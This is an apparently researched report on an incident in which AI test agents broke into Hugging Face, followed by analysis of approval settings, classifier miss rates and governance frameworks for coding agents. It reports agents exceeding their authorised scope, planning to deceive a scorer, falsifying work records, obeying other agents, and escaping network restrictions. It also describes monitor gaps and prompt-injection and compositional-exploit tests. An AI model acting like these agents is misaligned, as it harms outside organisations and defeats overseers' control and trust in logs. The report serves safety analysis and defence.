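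Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and datasets. The agents altered one private code repository and opened a draft pull request, which nobody merged. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so a change to its published software could have turned the break-in into a supply-chain attack.

The agents also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored files in a stranger's account at another service, which OpenAI doesn't name. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems and may have exposed some of it to the internet. One of the models involved belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

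After the break-in, Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their tokens. When its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off comparable safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run itself, for the analysis.

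### Nine days until OpenAI knew

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents first obtain private data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
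| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The alarm on 19 July concerned the agents' later attack on OpenAI, not the one on Hugging Face. While following it up, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to learn about the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face might also have connected the break-in to OpenAI, because its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

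OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate knowing what to look for, and in June its staff had received an alarm and let the test continue.

### What the agents wanted

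The first explanation was that the agents came to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face inferred this from its logs, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI likewise reported that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and classed this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

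Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the flag for any task. They held back because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how this scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

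The agents attacked another company largely to learn about such a check, but OpenAI had not set one up. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out.

The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
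| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These counts are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, sorted the records, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. They also found that the two leading motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's record to study the scorer.

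Wijk and colleagues' reading explains why agents that already had the flags kept going, which the first account does not. Wijk and colleagues could also see the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had only the traces of their actions. The first account therefore seems incomplete rather than wrong. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later softened its wording about answer keys. The difference between the accounts matters for test design because hiding the solutions would not have removed the agents' main motive. Giving credit to agents that correctly report an impossible task would probably have helped more.

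### Whether the agents knew they had gone too far

The models' reasoning shows that many of them considered what they were doing to be cheating, although Fortune suggested in July that they might not have. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 records and often found agents writing that their own actions, or those of other agents, were not what the task intended. They found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

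This knowledge rarely changed what the agents did. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it went on using stolen credentials. So a written rule about the limits of the task was not enough to keep the agents within them, even when they had read and understood it.

The agents also took orders from one another. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to channels they improvised. Anyone with access to the package store could write on the message board, much as any outsider could send a false error report in the Sentry demonstration. After one agent accidentally posed as another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages digitally. A signature could confirm which agent had sent an order, but no agent on the board had the authority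 to order an attack on another company.

Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own work to deceive the scorer. At least 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The investigators saw no sign that the agents meant to mislead people. Even so, a company that wants to reconstruct an incident needs logs that its agents cannot change.

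### A rare accident or a learned habit

OpenAI's own findings suggest that the behaviour underlying the break-in was more common than the break-in itself, which OpenAI calls an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Its review of earlier training found that models had received rewards for getting around limits. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. In one of the training runs behind the research model, probing for ways around limits became more frequent as training went on.

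OpenAI also argues that its public products are much safer. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the agent framework and standing instructions from its products. Automatic approval would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the attack. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, on an incident it had already studied.

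Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents share what they find. If the reduction applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would remain. A single agent found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's data, and the others copied what it did.

### Misconfigured tests and other incidents

OpenAI's test setup had serious faults, including the impossible tasks and a package store that all the agents shared. But the agents had clear instructions and wrote that Hugging Face was outside them, so a better setup would have contained the behaviour without removing it. An agent can also attack a real company because it mistakes the company's system for part of the test. This may happen if the people running the test accidentally give it a route to the internet or fail to mark where the exercise ends. Correcting the setup should then solve most of the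 problem.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. In one case, a malicious package published by its Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems. The faulty setup explains how the agents could reach real organisations, but only the agents' reasoning could show whether they recognised the organisations as real.

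The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent, with 19 such actions in total. This is closer to a rate than what OpenAI has published. OpenAI has said only that it launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. Both figures come from security tests, so neither can be applied to an agent that updates software libraries in an office.

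Irregular, a company that tests AI models, was involved in further cases at Meta and Google. Dubach writes that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents may still have had similar causes. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July and blocked them from running again. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

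These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

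OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat includes several independent limits on network access, so that one flaw is no longer enough for an agent to escape. Staff are also now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about it is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June test, because the responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing the package store. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

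The outside review could not establish whether the plan addresses the causes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the official start at 26 June, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI also excluded the models' training, its own response and its planned fixes from the review. The investigators accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

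All public information about the role of training therefore comes from OpenAI. Its researchers know the training runs better than any outsider could, but they also have a stake in the findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside researchers trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

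### Legal responsibility

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents had done it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was not clear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

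Schneier, a security expert, asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that reached other people's computers. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI tried to contain its agents. The law's main offences require a person to access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face. It would be easier to argue that OpenAI was careless, because its staff restarted the test after seeing agents escape in May and June.

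On 30 September, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the break-in.

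## Permission settings: approval by a person, by a classifier or by nobody

OpenAI did not use automatic approval when it ran the test agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who starts a coding agent makes a similar choice about whether a person, a classifier or nobody approves its actions. People approve nearly every request they see, and in a large test commissioned by Anthropic, a classifier stopped a much larger number of dangerous commands than people did. But classifiers also miss some, so the damage also depends on what the agent can access.

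### The settings in Claude Code and Codex

An agent's autonomy depends more on its settings than on the product. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, uses a scale of autonomy from 0 (completing a line of code) to 5 (starting maintenance work unprompted). The same agent can be at level 2 when a developer approves each change and at level 4 when it works unattended and the developer sees only the result.

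The documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI describes four broad settings.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Asks before most file edits, commands and network connections | Asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| Allow a fixed range | Runs what its owner approved in advance and refuses the rest | Works inside its sandbox and never asks to leave it |
| Automatic approval | A classifier reviews most commands and network connections | A second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox |
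| No approval | Runs nearly everything immediately | Runs everything, without a sandbox |

By default, Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks its user when it needs to act outside it. Claude Code now defaults to automatic approval on every plan, except in organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where it still asks a person for approval by default. In October Anthropic announced that automatic approval would also become the default in most of its other apps.

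Automatic approval covers different actions in Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code's classifier skips file reads and most edits in the project folder but reviews most other commands. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer skips routine actions that the sandbox already permits. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

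A developer can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, such as deploy the software. Claude Code's classifier treats this as a ban as long as the instruction remains in the conversation. A written rule that forbids the command is safer because, as Anthropic notes, the program enforces it whatever the model decides.

### How people respond to requests

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the figure alone isn't proof, because most requests probably concern harmless commands that people are right to approve. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they clearly read some of what they see. But a developer may reject a plan for design reasons unrelated to safety.

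The rules that users write are better evidence that they tire of approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program in a common language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

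Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) accept that carefully approving every command works, but say it needs constant attention and removes most of the benefit of using an agent (*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*). They expect most developers to end up allowing everything.

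People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

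Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but few of the interruptions were clearly about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and in another 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Anyone who completed 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user, so the trend may partly reflect who kept using the product.

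### A direct comparison of people and a classifier

For its August post, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals. They rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent).

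The people rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rejection rate stayed the same.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the 937 that the classifier stopped alone. Under a rule that only required a person to approve each action, all 910 of the testers' mistaken approvals would count as human oversight.

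Developers are probably more careful with their own work than the testers were, since the testers worked on someone else's project and had nothing of their own at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to justify the new default. Even so, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result for people who face dozens of requests a day. The test is much weaker evidence about an expert who reviews one important change.

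Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

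### What automatic approval misses

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps hostile text in a file from reaching it. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions flagged in that first step. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first step alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, but the two steps together blocked only 0.4 percent.

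The second step also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its user's request, compared with 6.6 percent for the first step alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

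Other tests produced very different rates.

| Classifier | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Clearly dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code | 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |
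| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

The 81 percent comes from a pressure test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Its scenarios were deliberately unclear about permission, and Anthropic had found its classifier weakest in such cases. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary work, but it suggests that a developer should state exactly what the agent may change. The 17 percent is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic has also changed the model behind the classifier since then.

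Codex's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests that users had approved, so it rarely gets in their way. But the figure is weak evidence of safety because users approve almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

Anthropic's strongest claim is about prompt injection. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with automatic approval. But even without automatic approval, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. The test therefore mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks, and provides little evidence about the classifier. Automatic approval made a clearer difference in Codex, where it reduced the success rate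 of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19 to about 6 percent.

A set of 72 scenarios cannot represent every attack, and Friendly Fire got past both the model and the classifier in Claude Code. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that automatic approval is better than constant permission requests. But he points out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

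Anthropic says the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### A day with 200 actions

If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a developer spends 15 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take 50 minutes a day. If nobody reviews the actions and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error that day is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

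These rates are invented, but the same calculation gives the effect of any catch rate. The next table uses the rates from the study with 1,053 testers.

| Review | Errors caught | Developer's time per day | Chance of a serious error in a day | In 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| A person, as in the study | 13.6% | 50 minutes | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A classifier, as in the study | 89% | None | 10% | 89% |

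On these assumptions, the person spends almost an hour a day and barely reduces the risk. The classifier reduces it a lot, but the developer would probably still suffer a serious error within a month. Real errors may be rarer than one in 200 actions, and they are often less obvious than the commands in the study.

The calculation fails when someone attacks the agent, because the errors are then no longer independent. An agent may work for weeks without an error and then, once hijacked, take one harmful action after another for the same purpose. A low average error rate is therefore a poor guide to what happens during an attack.

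A developer could use the 50 minutes better by reviewing fewer actions. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, the developer would see one or two such actions a day and could spend ten minutes on each. However, Claude classified the actions, and agents in other jobs may take more irreversible ones. Someone also has to decide beforehand which kinds of action always need a person's approval.

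### Harm from a sequence of harmless steps

Reviewing actions one at a time also misses harm that occurs only when actions are combined. Suppose one tool checks a project's settings and writes a report, and another sends reports to an outside service that the team uses. A developer might reasonably approve each step on its own. But if the settings contain passwords and the first tool copies them into its report, the second tool sends the passwords out of the company.

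In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (November 2026), Shah and Kathrotia tested three Gemini models on 360 tasks they had written, in which ordinary tools could do harm when an agent used them in sequence. The unprotected agents did harm 73 to 85 percent of the time. Five scanners examined each tool separately and correctly flagged none of them, since no individual tool contained hostile code.

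Shah and Kathrotia tested scanners that check tools before anyone uses them, so their result doesn't give a failure rate for automatic approval. Claude Code's classifier has more information than those scanners, because it receives earlier commands as well as the current one. But it doesn't receive the commands' output, so it may not detect that a report contains passwords. A person who approves one command at a time may also miss this, especially if the relevant file appeared fifty requests earlier. Missing context is also why task splitting made the agents in OS-BLIND and the GTG-1002 campaign harder to stop.

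To catch such a sequence, a reviewer has to know where the data came from and where it is going. Shah and Kathrotia built a system that tracks both and blocks secrets from leaving, even after they pass through several files. In their own tests, it blocked almost every harmful sequence, while the agent still completed 98 percent of ordinary development tasks. Treating a whole settings file as secret caused false alarms in 10 percent of ordinary cases. They reduced this to 2 percent by distinguishing passwords from harmless settings in the same file.

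### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox limits the damage from a wrong approval, whoever gave it. It also reduces the number of approvals needed. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. If the same proportions applied to the developer with 200 actions a day, about 14 would need review, which would take less than four minutes.

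Some legitimate work needs extra preparation to run in a sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability and many tools need access to the network or other parts of the machine. The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox. OpenAI advises developers to save their work in version control often so they can undo the agent's changes.

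Network restrictions make it harder for a hijacked agent to fetch hostile code or send data to a stranger. OpenAI's policy, described in *Running Codex safely*, allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This also prevents the agent from freely downloading a new library or reading a website that nobody anticipated. Codex partly makes up for this by searching a stored copy of the web, but the stored pages may be out of date. OpenAI still treats them as untrusted because they can also contain hostile instructions.

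A team can limit the damage from stolen tokens by giving the agent tokens that grant few permissions and expire quickly. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless to the attackers in the second wave of the Nx attack. Shah and Kathrotia go further and give each tool its own permissions, which end when the tool finishes. But someone has to declare in advance which files and sites each tool needs, and the job fails if they leave something out. A long job may also stop halfway when its token expires.

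Vyskočil and colleagues argue that an agent should not be able to read any key, even the one it needs to reach its own model provider. A separate program can hold the key and add it to the agent's requests. A hijacked agent then can't steal the key, though it may still misuse the connection while it runs. The extra program also takes work to set up and can break.

Publishing rights should belong to a separate account that the agent can't use, and tokens for test releases should not also work for real ones, as they did at Cline. By default, Claude Code's automatic approval lets the agent send changes to the main branch of its project. If the company's build pipeline publishes whatever arrives there, the agent can in effect release software, unless the code-hosting service requires a person's approval first.

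Under such a rule, a fix the agent finishes at night waits until someone is awake to release it, so the team may need a person on call for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The rule helps less in a project with only one maintainer, who would be approving a release from their own agent. But that maintainer would still make only one decision per release, and could compare the whole change with what they had asked for.

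## Rules and proposals on how much autonomy to grant

Requiring a person to approve each release settles only where human approval is needed. It doesn't settle which tasks an agent may take on, what authority it gets for them, or who is responsible for any harm. A good decision on one of these issues doesn't make up for a bad decision on another. Cline gave its sorting agent a harmless task, but also gave it tools that could run any command. OpenAI told its test agents which attacks were off limits, but let them use a package store through which they reached the internet.

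### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argue that developers should always keep some human control over an agent. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into seventeen months later. They collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys and research, and sorted the possible benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They considered how these benefits and harms change as users give up control. Some benefits grow, including efficiency and help with complex tasks, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. They foresaw harms from full autonomy and found no clear benefit.

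The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good reason to involve people when a mistake would be catastrophic, but it is a weaker guide to coding agents, because a developer who approves a command often has nothing independent to check it against.

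The argument also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues list five levels of autonomy in a table, and at the highest level a model creates and runs new code. By that test, Claude Code and Codex are fully autonomous whenever they write a script and run it. Their text defines the term more narrowly, as covering only agents that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, which fits only a narrow definition.

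The narrow definition makes the conclusion easier to accept, since few people defend agents with no limits. But a flaw in a limit may go unnoticed until an agent gets past it. OpenAI had put its test agents in sandboxes, so a ban on building unconstrained agents would not have covered them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a developer can block an agent's contact with outsiders at lower levels of autonomy, but loses control when the agent can write its own code, because that code may cause breaches nobody foresaw. However, a sandbox without network access restricts the agent's own code as much as anyone else's, so the developer can still block outside contact unless the sandbox fails.

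The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that an agent's autonomy is a poor measure of its danger. An agent that can use only a calculator may do little harm even if it runs unsupervised all day, while one with a publishing token could do a lot of harm after a single careless approval. The study with 1,053 testers also showed that people approve most of what agents ask for. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that they want reliable ways to override agents and clear limits on what agents can do, neither of which requires a person to approve every step. That is a good answer, but it shifts the argument from how often an agent asks for approval to what it can access.

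### Levels based on the user's role

Developers who grant an agent less than full autonomy need a way to describe how much it has. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the first such scale had ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry now uses a scale for self-driving. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels based on what the user does.

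| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent down |

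Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action and let a weaker one do simple tasks alone. The range of permission settings in Claude Code and Codex supports this.

They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that developers may be justified in building such agents for a closed environment, or where people would introduce errors that the agent would avoid. Even then, the user keeps an emergency off-switch. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep "some level of control", so the two groups may disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

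Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users at level 4 from approving everything without thought, and how an agent at that level can reliably recognise a consequential action. They also worry that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier steps.

A more basic objection is that these levels don't measure authority. A level 4 agent on a disposable machine is much safer than a level 4 agent with credentials for a company's cloud. Feng and colleagues accept this and treat the agent's tools separately, under the term "agency". A company that uses the levels therefore also needs a list of what each agent can access.

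A single level of autonomy may also be too coarse for a whole job. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) assigns levels by task and context, and separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to divide it up, to start it, or to change how people and agents work together. Under this scheme, a company could let an agent run tests without asking but not let it start an update on its own initiative.

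Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, with evidence that the agent never exceeds a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests, then certify the agent for one set of tools and one environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed.

This could work for an agent with a fixed job, such as sorting bug reports, but it seems impractical for a developer's coding agent, whose tools change whenever the developer adds a skill or plugin. Another weakness of the proposed test is that an agent would do very well if it completed its tasks by breaking out of its sandbox. The evaluator gives an agent increasing help until it completes enough tasks, then assigns a level based on the help it needed.

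### Defence at machine speed

Some defenders want to give the agents that protect networks more autonomy. They argue that attackers' agents can finish an attack before anyone approves a response, so defensive agents must act without waiting for approval. John Hultquist of Google has urged defenders to adopt defensive agents.

The published attack times support this only in part. The PaperCut break-ins took 26 seconds, which was too fast for any approval. But the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate and GTG-1002's agents needed between one and four hours, so an on-call responder who answered an alarm within ten minutes could have approved a response in time. Operation Snowball lasted more than two weeks even though security software blocked some of its steps, so faster approval would have made little difference.

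Whether an agent should act without asking also depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage an attacker does while the agent waits, and *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm. If a person would always decide correctly, acting at once is better on average when *p* is greater than *F* / (*D* + *F*). Suppose an attacker would do $50,000 of damage during the wait. If disconnecting one laptop by mistake costs $500, the agent should act when the alarm has more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. If the response would stop a sales system at a cost of $200,000, the threshold rises to 80 percent. These amounts are invented, but they show why the same rule should not apply to all defensive actions.

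The strongest argument against autonomous defence is that attackers can exploit it. An intruder could set off false alarms to make the agent shut down the company's own systems. A defensive agent also reads emails, logs and files that attackers can write to, and it often has broad permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six national cyber agencies, describes an agent allowed to install updates on a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence in the process.

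The defenders' case is much stronger for responses that only reduce access and are quick to undo, such as disconnecting a machine or suspending a token. A company can authorise these in advance, and an ordinary program can often carry them out without a language model. The six agencies themselves recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and they want agents to stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain. But during an attack, an agent that stops may leave the intruder connected, so the operator has to decide beforehand which state is safe.

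### Guidance from six cyber agencies

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from two US cyber agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and to consider simpler solutions first, including dropping a task that has little value. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and should not be able to change those permissions.

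The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. Their examples are resetting systems, sending traffic out of the network and deleting critical records. If anyone asks an agent to delete logs, a person should review the request first. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

If an operator lists the consequential actions, the agent doesn't have to recognise them itself, which partly answers Feng and colleagues' question about how it could. But a list won't include every harmful combination of ordinary steps.

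The advice on low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with how companies use coding agents. The agencies set no threshold and leave organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. On a strict reading, a company shouldn't let an agent work on software that handles payments or patient records, even in a sandbox. Few software companies are likely to accept that. The advice on permissions and approval is more practical because a company could follow it without giving up its agents.

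The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies say not to treat it as legal advice. Their description of an agent covers a developer's coding agent, but they wrote the guidance for organisations, so developers would normally get it through an employer.

### Singapore's framework

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presented the framework in January as guidance for organisations. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is now in version 1.5, which draws on comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA published it in May and updated it in June.

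IMDA separates what an agent can do from how much it decides for itself, using a software-engineering agent as an example. One version may read any file to diagnose a problem but can't change anything. Another has more power but less autonomy, because it can change files and browse the web but needs approval for each step or has to follow a fixed procedure. An agent that writes, tests and deploys fixes independently is high in both.

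Companies should set an agent's limits according to how likely an error is, how bad it would be and whether they could reverse it. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may ignore or lose. It also advises companies to track how often reviewers reject requests and how long they take to decide. These records would show, for example, if a reviewer approves everything within two seconds and is probably not reading the requests.

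One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe an error would be, whether it could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review every step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Acts without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
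| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting categories | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Production releases, security changes, changes to permissions | None |

The method is sensible, but Dayos may be wrong to classify password resets as fully reversible. An attacker who tricks the agent into resetting an employee's password can read that person's files within minutes, and a second reset doesn't undo that. A reviewer might not discover it for two weeks. A company using this method should ask what an attacker could do before anyone reverses the action.

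IMDA says that, as a general rule, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. This rule offers little protection when a developer's own account can publish software. In that case, IMDA's advice to give an agent only the minimum access it needs is more useful.

The framework is voluntary. It covers agents that an organisation builds or buys, so a company could apply it to the coding agents its staff use. It isn't written for personal projects, although much of the advice would still make sense for them.

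### NIST's work on hijacking and standards

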